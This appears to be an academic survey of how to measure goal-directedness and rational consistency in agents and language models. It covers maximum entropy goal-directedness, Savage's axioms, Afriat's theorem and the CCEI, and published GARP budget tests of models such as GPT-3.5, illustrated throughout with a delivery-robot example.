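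One way to impose this requirement is to define utility over outcomes, such as arrival times, rather than over the agent's actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Such a penalty would disfavour the greedy pair but not zero reward. Restricting utility to outcomes also has a drawback, since some agents care about their actions themselves, such as a person who wants to keep a promise whatever the consequences.

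### How much rationality is enough

Dennett asked what could guide our choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the particular agent's psychology, so we need a theory of which inferences are easy for it and another of how its memory works. For example, suppose a man believes his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and knows he is playing it. Failing to see that the landlord will be angry is a serious failure if he has both facts in mind, but a much less serious one if he has simply not connected them. By the same standard, we can excuse the robot for missing a five-turn route but not for repeatedly missing a one-turn shortcut on its map.

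From this we can tell which failures matter most, but not how many an agent may have. Cherniak accepts this vagueness, pointing out that we can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without measuring how much weight it can bear. But an auditor comparing two trained systems needs a more exact limit.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its capabilities allow, 0 means it does only as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. Suppose the fastest route the robot can find takes nine minutes, and a random choice among the routes it can find takes fifteen on average. If its trips average twelve minutes, it has made half of the possible improvement over chance and scores 0.5. If they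 average eighteen, it scores −0.5. If it took the six-minute alley, it would score 1.5, which would mean we had underestimated its capabilities.

Measuring capability separately is important because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. But a capability test is accurate only if the agent tries to do well. An agent that was equally half-hearted in the test and the task would score 1.

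### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid a separate capability test by considering every level of competence at once. They start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

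A utility function predicts nothing until we specify how good the agent is at pursuing it. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy measures randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its level of success. When the agent makes a single decision, these policies are the noisily rational ones:

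P_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The rationality parameter β is zero for an agent that chooses at random and very large for one that always chooses the best action. Here β can also be negative, for an agent that tends to choose badly. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(a) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the actions the agent takes, and n is the number of actions available. If the agent makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

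In their example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The noisily rational policy with that expected utility also moves towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The calculation then goes as follows:

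- The average log probability under this policy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- Under random guessing, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

If we assumed that the mouse found the cheese 90% of the time, the score would be only 0.15, because the actual mouse makes more mistakes than that. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best β halves.

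The score depends on the task's difficulty as well as on the agent. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When they made an optimal policy more random, its score fell towards 0. An optimal agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

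On its round trip, the robot chooses between two roads twice, so the formula gives a highest possible score of 2 × 0.69, or about 1.39.

| Reward function | MEG | MEG, negative if worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: reward for whatever the robot did | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Anti-greedy: penalty for whatever the robot did | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for short trips | 0 | 0 |

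The anti-greedy reward function gets the maximum score because, with a negative β, it predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that minimises a utility function scores as highly as one that maximises it, and they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random. The greedy reward function still scores 1.39 after this correction, so we also need to require that utility depend only on outcomes.

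The last row shows a limitation of MEG for agents with false beliefs. The robot takes the alley on half of its trips, as it would if it chose by coin toss, so assuming that it wants short trips does not improve our predictions. But if we use the travel times the robot believes, including seventeen minutes for the alley in the morning, its choices are optimal and the score rises to 1.39. MEG allows for random errors but not for systematic ones, unless we include them in the model.

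### Is the measure too permissive?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that the measure gives the wrong results when an agent cannot affect whether it reaches a goal. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that wants cheese. The paper also considers a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. It concludes that, without further qualification, any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence.

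MacDermott and colleagues' paper already contains a reply, a proof that an agent scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but respond that 0 is also the highest score available in such a case, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means that none of those behaviours is detectably goal-directed, so the measure is hardly permissive here.

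They are less sure whether the proof covers the black hole, because the mouse does choose a direction. The definition gives 0 here as well. If both directions have the same utility, every β predicts a random choice, so none predicts the mouse's behaviour better than chance. The examples still show that a score of 0 is ambiguous, since a stone that craved cheese and a stone that craved nothing would both get it. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

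Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. These goals get the same score whenever they would lead to the same actions. We could separate some of them by swapping the cheese for other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that we have not tested. The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. MacDermott and colleagues note that almost any deterministic policy looks fully directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

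Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system and that goal-directedness scores only describe how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because they follow Dennett in tying goals to useful predictions and describe MEG as a measure of evidence. The disagreement matters less in practice if rival descriptions of an agent's goal predict the same behaviour in the situations we care about. For example, a dispatcher needs to know whether the robot's goal is short trips or early arrivals only if the two goals would lead it to take different roads.

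Looking inside a system might settle some of these questions, but Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about that too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because the networks were very simple and the classifiers saw only the raw weights. Researchers have had more success with activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it processes an input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a language model trained only on lists of moves in Othello. Classifiers could identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a representation of the board is closer to a belief than to a goal, so neither result shows whether goals can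 be read from larger models.

### Whether language models qualify

According to interpretationism, a view associated with Davidson and Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. A somewhat less accurate explanation can still be better if it is much easier to use. Atomic physics would in principle predict whether a friend will buy coffee, but it is far more practical to base the prediction on whether the friend wants some.

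Interpretationists can make a similar case for language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu, it may write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the model's training data and billions of weights, but we can predict it much more easily by supposing that the model believes what we told it. Lederman and Mahowald accept that models sometimes contradict themselves, but argue that this counts against attributing beliefs to them only if it is widespread. If a model gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. Like Cherniak, they tolerate only limited inconsistency. They also stress that having beliefs and desires in this sense does not require consciousness.

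A sceptical alternative is that language models, like libraries or printing presses, are cultural technologies that pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or desires of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this bibliotechnism and defend it against the objection that models produce new sentences. A photocopy of a sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to the original. New sentences from a language model could similarly inherit their meaning from the words and patterns in its training data.

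New names are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to invent a name for a real historical figure, it described the life of "Marion Starlight", who appears to be the French revolutionary Robespierre. Nobody had used that name for him before, so its reference could not have come from the training data. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, which suggests that the model had one. A bibliotechnist could reply that the name refers to nobody, even though it seems natural to read it as Robespierre's. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply and claim only that such cases are some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions.

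For preferences, it matters more whether models act consistently enough for goals to explain what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They reject the common objections that models have no senses, only predict the next word, and rely on memorised text and shortcuts. But they find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive, although models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning we would expect from an agent with beliefs and desires. David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-desire" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire, whether or not it has a mind. An observer can therefore estimate a model's quasi-desires without first settling whether it really wants anything.

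Even if language models have beliefs, inconsistency might not count as a failure in them. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational systems, which violate norms of rationality, from arational ones such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply. They argue that a false belief is defective, whereas a model trained only to predict text is doing its job if it matches its training data, true or not. They conclude that such a model's internal states are not beliefs and that the model is arational. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because it makes truth a standard for those states to meet. They acknowledge that human raters may instead be rewarding what the raters believe to be true, which would weaken the connection to truth.

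They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement. We ask the model whether the statement is true and divide the probability that it agrees by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. For example, if it has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the same method gives 0.5 for the opposite statement, the two degrees of belief add up to 1.25, when they should add up to 1. Lowering them to 0.625 and 0.375 would bring them closer to the truth, as measured by the sum of squared errors, whichever statement was true. This gives a model that aims at truth a reason to be consistent, which a model that only predicts text lacks.

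In practice, it is hard to tell whether an inconsistent model is failing to meet this standard or accurately reflecting its training data. Most models learn from text by people who contradict one another, and are trained for truthfulness later. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text with a known amount of inconsistency to separate these explanations. They discuss only beliefs and leave desires for later work, so it remains open whether a cycle in a language model's preferences is an error or an accurate reflection of the conflicting preferences of the people who wrote its training data.

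## Testing whether choices fit a single probability and utility

Cherniak's conditions allow considerable inconsistency, but they don't provide a way to measure how strong an agent's preferences are. Leonard Savage required far more consistency, which let him represent preferences numerically. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if it gave every event a probability and every outcome a utility, and maximised expected utility. Economists later found versions of this result that need only a few choices, and researchers have begun to apply some of them to language models.

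### Savage's axioms

Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. For the delivery robot, the states are "gate open" and "gate locked", and the outcomes are trips of six, nine and seventeen minutes. We observe only which acts the agent prefers and derive its probabilities and utilities from those preferences.

The ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two acts, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a robot that prefers the alley to the canal road and the canal road to the high street also prefers the alley to the high street. Completeness is demanding because Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. With two states and three outcomes, the robot must rank nine acts, including a road that takes six minutes when its gate is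 locked and seventeen when it is open.

According to the sure-thing principle, if two acts give the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them. Suppose that on market days the police close both the alley and the canal road, so the robot has to use the high street, which takes twelve minutes. If roadworks raise this to twenty minutes, a plan to use the alley and a plan to use the canal road both take eight minutes longer on market days, so the robot should rank them as it did before. The term for market days is the same in both plans' expected utilities, so it cancels when they are compared.

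People often violate this principle. In the Allais paradox, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $1 million whatever the number, and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates the principle because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. We cannot tell from Savage's axioms whether these people are making a mistake or really value certainty.

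*Great Expectations. Part I*, a paper on generalised expected utility, restates the remaining axioms. One requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whichever event occurs, unless it treats the event as impossible. Another requires that the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The agent must also prefer some outcome to another, which rules out the robot with zero reward everywhere. The states must be divisible so finely that changing what happens in any one piece never reverses a strict preference. The last axiom matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

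### What the theorem returns

We can measure the robot's probability that the gate is open by using a wheel with 100 sectors, each of which it is equally willing to bet on. We let the robot choose between a prize if the gate is open and the same prize if the wheel stops in one of the first n sectors, and raise n until it is indifferent. If that happens at n = 70, its probability is 0.7.

Next, we set the utility of a seventeen-minute trip to 0 and that of a six-minute trip to 1, and offer the robot gambles between them, as Amin and Singh do to find rewards. If the robot is indifferent between a guaranteed nine-minute trip and a gamble with an 8/11 chance of six minutes and a 3/11 chance of seventeen, then nine minutes has a utility of 8/11. These utilities are equivalent to the ones we used earlier, since adding 17 to −6, −9 and −17 and dividing by 11 gives 1, 8/11 and 0. As with rewards,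 the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but Savage proved that the utility function is otherwise unique, and so is the probability.

However, the probability is unique only if we assume that each outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose that one robot thinks that rain is as likely as not and cares equally about a saved minute in either weather. Another thinks that dry weather has a probability of 2/3 and rain 1/3, and it weights its utilities by 0.75 on dry days and by 1.5 on wet ones. For an outcome with utility u, the contributions to expected utility are:

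- Dry: 1/2 × u = 2/3 × 0.75u
- Wet: 1/2 × u = 1/3 × 1.5u

The two robots make the same choice every time, so we could not work out which one we have from its choices between acts. Savage's axioms do not help, because they require the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state but do not let us check whether the differences between outcomes matter equally across states. If it rains on half of all days, we would have to say that the first robot's beliefs are accurate and that the second underestimates the chance of rain.

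*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies Savage's framework to machines that learn what people want, without assuming that utility is independent of the state. The machine learns the value of each act directly, without separating beliefs from tastes. This is enough to predict choices, but finding an agent's mistakes requires separating the two, so that unusual tastes are not counted as mistakes along with false beliefs.

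### Why one violation voids the theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, for a similar set of axioms, that we can represent an agent's judgements by numbers if they satisfy the axioms. Anything that maximises expected utility satisfies the ordering axiom and the sure-thing principle, so if an agent violates either even once, no probability and utility fit all of its preferences. For example, if the robot's preferences among the three roads form a cycle, the utility of the alley would have to be greater than itself.

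The theorem also doesn't identify the closest probability and utility when no pair fits the choices exactly. A robot that ranks its roads perfectly but misses a turning one morning in a thousand has no representation, and neither does one that chooses by coin toss. We could treat choice as random, as random utility models do, or measure how far the choices are from fitting a single probability and utility.

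Savage's axioms are also hard to test on real agents, because they apply to preferences over every conceivable act and we observe only a few choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes that evaluators of AI systems instead use theorems designed for finite data. Evaluators can make up choice problems, give them to a model and check whether its answers are consistent with each other, without knowing the right answers. If the model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that it violates the chosen standard of rationality.

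His simplest example involves only probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The language model we considered earlier had degrees of belief of 0.75 in a statement and 0.5 in its opposite. It would pay 1.25 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so it would lose 0.25 whatever happened. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed loss per unit staked, which is 0.125 here.

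### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem concerns agents that spend a budget. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, its choice reveals a preference for the bundle it bought. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of revealed preferences that include a strict one. Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra units never become more valuable as the agent gets more of them).

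Like Savage, Afriat has to assume that the agent cares about something, because a constant utility function fits any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. He assumes that for every bundle, there is a nearby one that the agent strictly prefers. The theorem implies that if any utility function of this kind fits the data, a concave and increasing one does too, so budget choices like these can never show that an agent's utility is not concave.

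Suppose we give the robot 10 credits a day to spend on tickets. An open ticket gives one unit of battery charge if the gate is open, and a locked ticket gives one unit if the gate is locked. On Monday, open tickets cost 1 credit and locked tickets cost 2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. We write (2, 4) for two open tickets and four locked ones.

A robot that buys (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday spends 10 credits each day. But (4, 2) would have cost only 4 + 4 = 8 on Monday, so Monday's choice reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). On Tuesday, (2, 4) would also have cost 8, so Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite preference. The robot's choices violate GARP, so no increasing utility function fits them.

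The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973, measures how badly an agent fails the test. We multiply every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, and count a choice as revealing a preference only over bundles that the agent could have afforded with the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains. For this robot, the comparisons no longer count once 10e falls below 8. When e is 0.8, the two bundles cost exactly as much as the reduced budgets, so neither preference is strict and the CCEI is 0.8.

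Andrews warns that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. If the robot had bought 3⅓ tickets of each kind on Tuesday, that bundle would have cost exactly 10 on Monday. Monday's choice would then reveal a weak preference for (2, 4) over the Tuesday bundle, while Tuesday's choice would reveal a strict preference for the Tuesday bundle over (2, 4). This violates GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because even the smallest reduction in Monday's budget removes the violation. Drawing prices at random avoids the problem because such exact ties then have probability zero.

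### A test for expected utility

Now suppose that a robot, again spending 10 credits each day, buys (1, 4.5) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. On Monday, (3, 4) would have cost 11 credits, more than it had, so only Tuesday's choice reveals a preference and there is no cycle. The choices pass GARP, and Afriat's theorem shows how to build a utility function that fits them. If a is the number of open tickets and b is the number of locked ones, one such function is the smaller of 4(a + 2b − 10) and 2a + b − 6. The robot's purchases have a utility of 0 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, the highest it could afford on each day.

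But no expected utility fits, as long as utility is concave and the robot's beliefs stay the same. If the robot maximises expected utility, the last credit it spends on either kind of ticket must buy the same amount of it. For each day t and state s,

μ(s) × u′(x_t(s)) = λ_t × p_t(s)

where μ(s) is the probability of the state, x_t(s) is the number of tickets that pay in it and p_t(s) is their price. The term u′ is the extra utility from a little more charge, and λ_t is how much an extra credit is worth that day. We can compare Tuesday's three open tickets with Monday's one, and Monday's 4.5 locked tickets with Tuesday's four:

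[u′(3) / u′(1)] × [u′(4.5) / u′(4)] = (2/1) × (2/1) = 4

The probabilities and the values of a credit cancel because each state and each day appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. If utility is concave, having more charge never makes an extra unit more valuable, so neither fraction on the left can exceed 1 and their product can't be 4.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito generalised this argument into an axiom in 2015. It applies to any combination of price ratios that each have the price of the larger quantity on top, provided that each state and each day appears as often on top as below. The product of these ratios must be at most 1. They proved that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they maximise expected utility for some concave, increasing utility function and some positive probabilities for the states. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique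 (2019) describes this and several related tests as requiring that demand slope down after allowing for agents' beliefs, meaning that agents buy less of what costs more.

Those allowances make the test much weaker than it would be with known probabilities. If the robot knew that the gate was open on half of all days, it would fail the test on Monday's purchase alone, because it bought more of the costlier ticket. When we don't know the robot's beliefs, we can explain that purchase by supposing that it expects the gate to be locked. The robot then fails only when we consider Monday's and Tuesday's purchases together.

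We can also use the price product to work out how much the robot's beliefs would have to change to explain its choices. Its odds on the gate being open would have to be at least four times as high on Tuesday as on Monday. If the robot had logarithmic utility, for example, it would divide its budget in proportion to its probabilities. It spent 10% of its budget on open tickets on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, so its probability that the gate was open would have risen from 0.1 to 0.6. That change would be reasonable if it had seen the gate open on Monday night, so we need to keep an agent's information fixed between choices before we count a failure against it.

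Letting utility depend on the state would not help here, because each comparison is within one state. Instead, the value of a payment in one state could depend on what the robot would have got in the other, as in the function we built from Afriat's theorem. The robot may also like gambling, which would violate the assumption of concave utility.

Andrews proposes an index E for this test that works like the CCEI. We multiply the larger quantity in each comparison by e and discard the comparison if that quantity is no longer the larger one. E is the largest e at which the choices pass the test.

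| Monday's choice, then Tuesday's | GARP | CCEI | Expected-utility test | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), then (4, 2) | fails | 0.8 | fails | 0.5 |
| (1, 4.5), then (3, 4) | passes | 1 | fails | 0.89 |

The value 0.89 is 4/4.5, the point at which Monday's locked tickets no longer outnumber Tuesday's. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) instead measures the distance as the smallest adjustment to beliefs, prices or utilities that would make the choices fit. This measure is easier to interpret, but Andrews points out that it depends only on the order of the quantities, so a small change in what the agent buys either leaves the index unchanged or makes it jump.

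*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports an experiment that tested people with budgets and tickets of this kind. Andrews writes that such tests of expected utility "appear not to exist" for language models. Researchers have used lotteries to test models against the axioms of expected utility, but those tests do not check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's choices.

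### Budget tests of language models

Several studies have run GARP tests on language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time and far weaker than today's models. They asked it to divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices, and calculated each score from 25 of these choices. The goods were payments from two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to the model and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They collected 100 scores in each of these four domains, and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

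| Mean CCEI | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice among 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, the model had no violations in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the domain. Its scores barely changed when Chen and colleagues made its answers more random or told it to act as an elderly person or a young child. But they fell sharply when the prompt gave the number of points per unit of a good instead of the number of units per point, although both describe the same budgets. People's scores also fell, but by less. One explanation the paper offers is that the model falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording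 is unfamiliar. A utility function fitted to the standard wording would therefore not have predicted what the model would do when the same situation was worded differently.

A high score is weak evidence of consistency unless a careless agent would get a low one. Our two-day test is very weak by this standard. A robot that picked at random along each budget line would violate GARP only if it bought fewer than 3⅓ open tickets on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ locked ones on Tuesday. Each has a probability of 1/3, so eight random robots in nine would pass. By contrast, 99.9% of the random choosers that Chen and colleagues simulated violated GARP at least once in 25 choices. We can correct for a test's weakness by subtracting the average score of random choosers, as *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) does for shoppers. A CCEI of 0.95 is much stronger evidence of consistency if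 random choosers average 0.6 than if they average 0.9.

Later tests found similarly high scores. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports mean CCEIs of 1.000 for GPT, 1.000 for DeepSeek, 0.953 for Llama and 0.980 for Qwen in choices about risk, and between 0.968 and 0.999 in choices about sharing. Comparable experiments with people gave averages from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. Simulated random choosers again scored significantly lower than every model. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extended GARP to moral questions by giving models the same survey repeatedly, with different but overlapping sets of answers to choose from. Its index is 1 minus the usual one, so 0 means perfect consistency.

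It is less clear how far these results generalise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews cites a study in which giving a model an expert role, such as biotechnologist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. He recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, since a model playing two different people need not have the same preferences in both roles. But he would count inconsistencies between two wordings of the same problem as violations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models are more coherent about the economic content of a choice than stable when economically irrelevant features change.

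Models do worse when researchers ask them for amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, given a description of that person's preferences. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, they should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $50. The models' answers were often far from consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. This matters for any assistant that estimates what its user wants by asking a model for numbers. It doesn't show that a model's own choices would be equally inconsistent, because the models were judging someone else's preferences.

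### Whether the representation describes the agent

Even perfect consistency would not show that an agent has the utility function fitted to its choices. A program that always spends half its budget on each good passes GARP with a CCEI of 1. Its choices maximise the product of the two quantities, but the program only performs a single division and takes no account of what the goods are for. GPT-3.5 was not following exactly this rule, since the preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated imply a stronger response to prices, but some other fixed rule might produce the same choices.

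Philosophers have made the same point about Savage's theorem. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) describes an agent whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, each equal to nine times a probability, plus one. If the robot has such beliefs and gives the gate an even chance of being open or locked, its degree of belief in each is 5.5. These add up to 11, but its degree of belief in a certainty is only 10, so they break the laws of probability. Yet if the robot subtracts 1 and divides by 9 when it weighs outcomes, it makes exactly the choices that expected utility recommends. The theorem therefore proves only that we can describe the robot's choices as if its beliefs were probabilities, not that they are.

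Zynda's example is only a change of units when the aim is to predict choices, but it is a problem for anyone who argues that an agent must really have probabilistic beliefs because its preferences satisfy the axioms. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), object to using the theorems in this way. They argue that people's actual preferences violate the axioms, and that even if they did not, we would need a further reason to identify the numbers in the representation with people's real beliefs and desires. For an artificial agent such as the robot, reading its software might provide that reason.

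A model could satisfy every axiom with absurd beliefs and a terrible utility function, so Andrews does not treat coherence as a sign of good values. He suggests that developers could use his indices as penalties in training, which would push a model's choices towards fitting some utility function without determining which one.

### Agents without a complete ranking

An agent can fail these tests without having made a mistake, because it may have no ranking of some options. Suppose that a robot cares about speed and safety but has no rate at which to trade one for the other. It may rank neither the alley nor the canal road above the other. This differs from indifference, where any small improvement to one option would make the robot prefer it. If a new surface takes ten seconds off the trip through the alley, the robot will prefer the resurfaced alley to the old one but still have no preference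 between the resurfaced alley and the canal road.

The robot that bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) could be like this if it gives weight to two considerations. One favours having exactly twice as many locked tickets as open ones, and the other favours the reverse, with more charge always better at a given ratio. At Monday's prices, (2, 4) is the best purchase by the first consideration, and at Tuesday's prices, (4, 2) is the best by the second. The robot never buys anything that is worse on both considerations than something else it could afford. It fails GARP with a CCEI of 0.8 even though neither choice goes against its preferences.

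Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result about people. Someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and will look imperfectly rational to a machine that learns from those choices. Developers often train language models on such data, asking people which of two answers is better without letting them reply that the two are incomparable. A noise model fitted to this data would count the lack of a ranking as error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests replacing each utility value with an interval, or using several utility functions at once, so that the agent prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree. It also argues that rational agents do not need a complete ranking, and that we could deliberately build AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but fit no single utility function.

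We could check for incomplete preferences by letting the agent decline to choose, or by seeing whether small improvements settle its choices. Neither check is decisive, since an agent may decline because the comparison is too hard to work out, and a careless agent might overlook a small improvement.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the many studies that describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. He argues that an agent wastes money only if it could have achieved the same thing for less. That thing can't be a level of utility, because no utility function fits the choices. It can't be the bundles the agent bought either. In one of his examples, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 spends 1 on each of two bundles. Buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of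 2, a saving of 35% rather than 20%.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a more exact interpretation. If the CCEI is 0.9, then for some utility function the agent could never have saved materially more than 10% of its spending while reaching the same utility. For any well-behaved utility function, it could have saved almost 10% at least once. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and Echenique himself recommends an earlier version of their wording. The dispute about what the number means is therefore largely settled, but only if researchers stop describing the index in terms of waste.

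His objection to ranking agents by the index is more serious for our purposes. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who switch between the same two sets of preferences. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst cycle and not on how often cycles occur. In another example, the agent whose preferences change more even gets the higher score. Comparing CCEIs could therefore badly mislead an observer who wants to know how often a robot errs.

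Other indices are better suited to that question. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices we can keep without violating GARP, which is nine out of ten for Alice and five out of ten for Bob. The money pump index measures how much an adversary could in principle extract from the agent. The robot with a CCEI of 0.8 spent 20 credits in total, and the other bundle was 2 credits cheaper on both Monday and Tuesday, so an adversary could extract 4 of the 20. Chen and colleagues computed both indices for GPT-3.5, which still did better than people when the standard wording was used. We should therefore report more than one index, and prefer a count of violations when we suspect that an agent has stable preferences but occasionally makes mistakes.

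### Agents that miss logical consequences

Under Savage's theory, a failure of reasoning either counts as a violation or is mistaken for a preference. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) represented some of these failures as a kind of uncertainty. He imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, so by Savage's theory anyone who wants more money and knows what a square root is should take the box. But a sensible person who does not know the digit may well prefer the certain $100.

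Lipman gives three reasons why the obvious remedy, adding every impossible state in advance (such as one in which the digit is 1), does not work. First, a person who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states and would have to rank an enormous number of new acts, which is a strange thing to require of someone who reasons badly. Second, it is unclear which impossible states to allow. If someone fails to see what 200 times 1 is, we need a state in which it is not 200. Third, Savage's method uses preferences conditional on learning that an event has happened, and nobody has sensible preferences conditional on learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a. Savage wrote in 1967 that he was inclined to think any such extension would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

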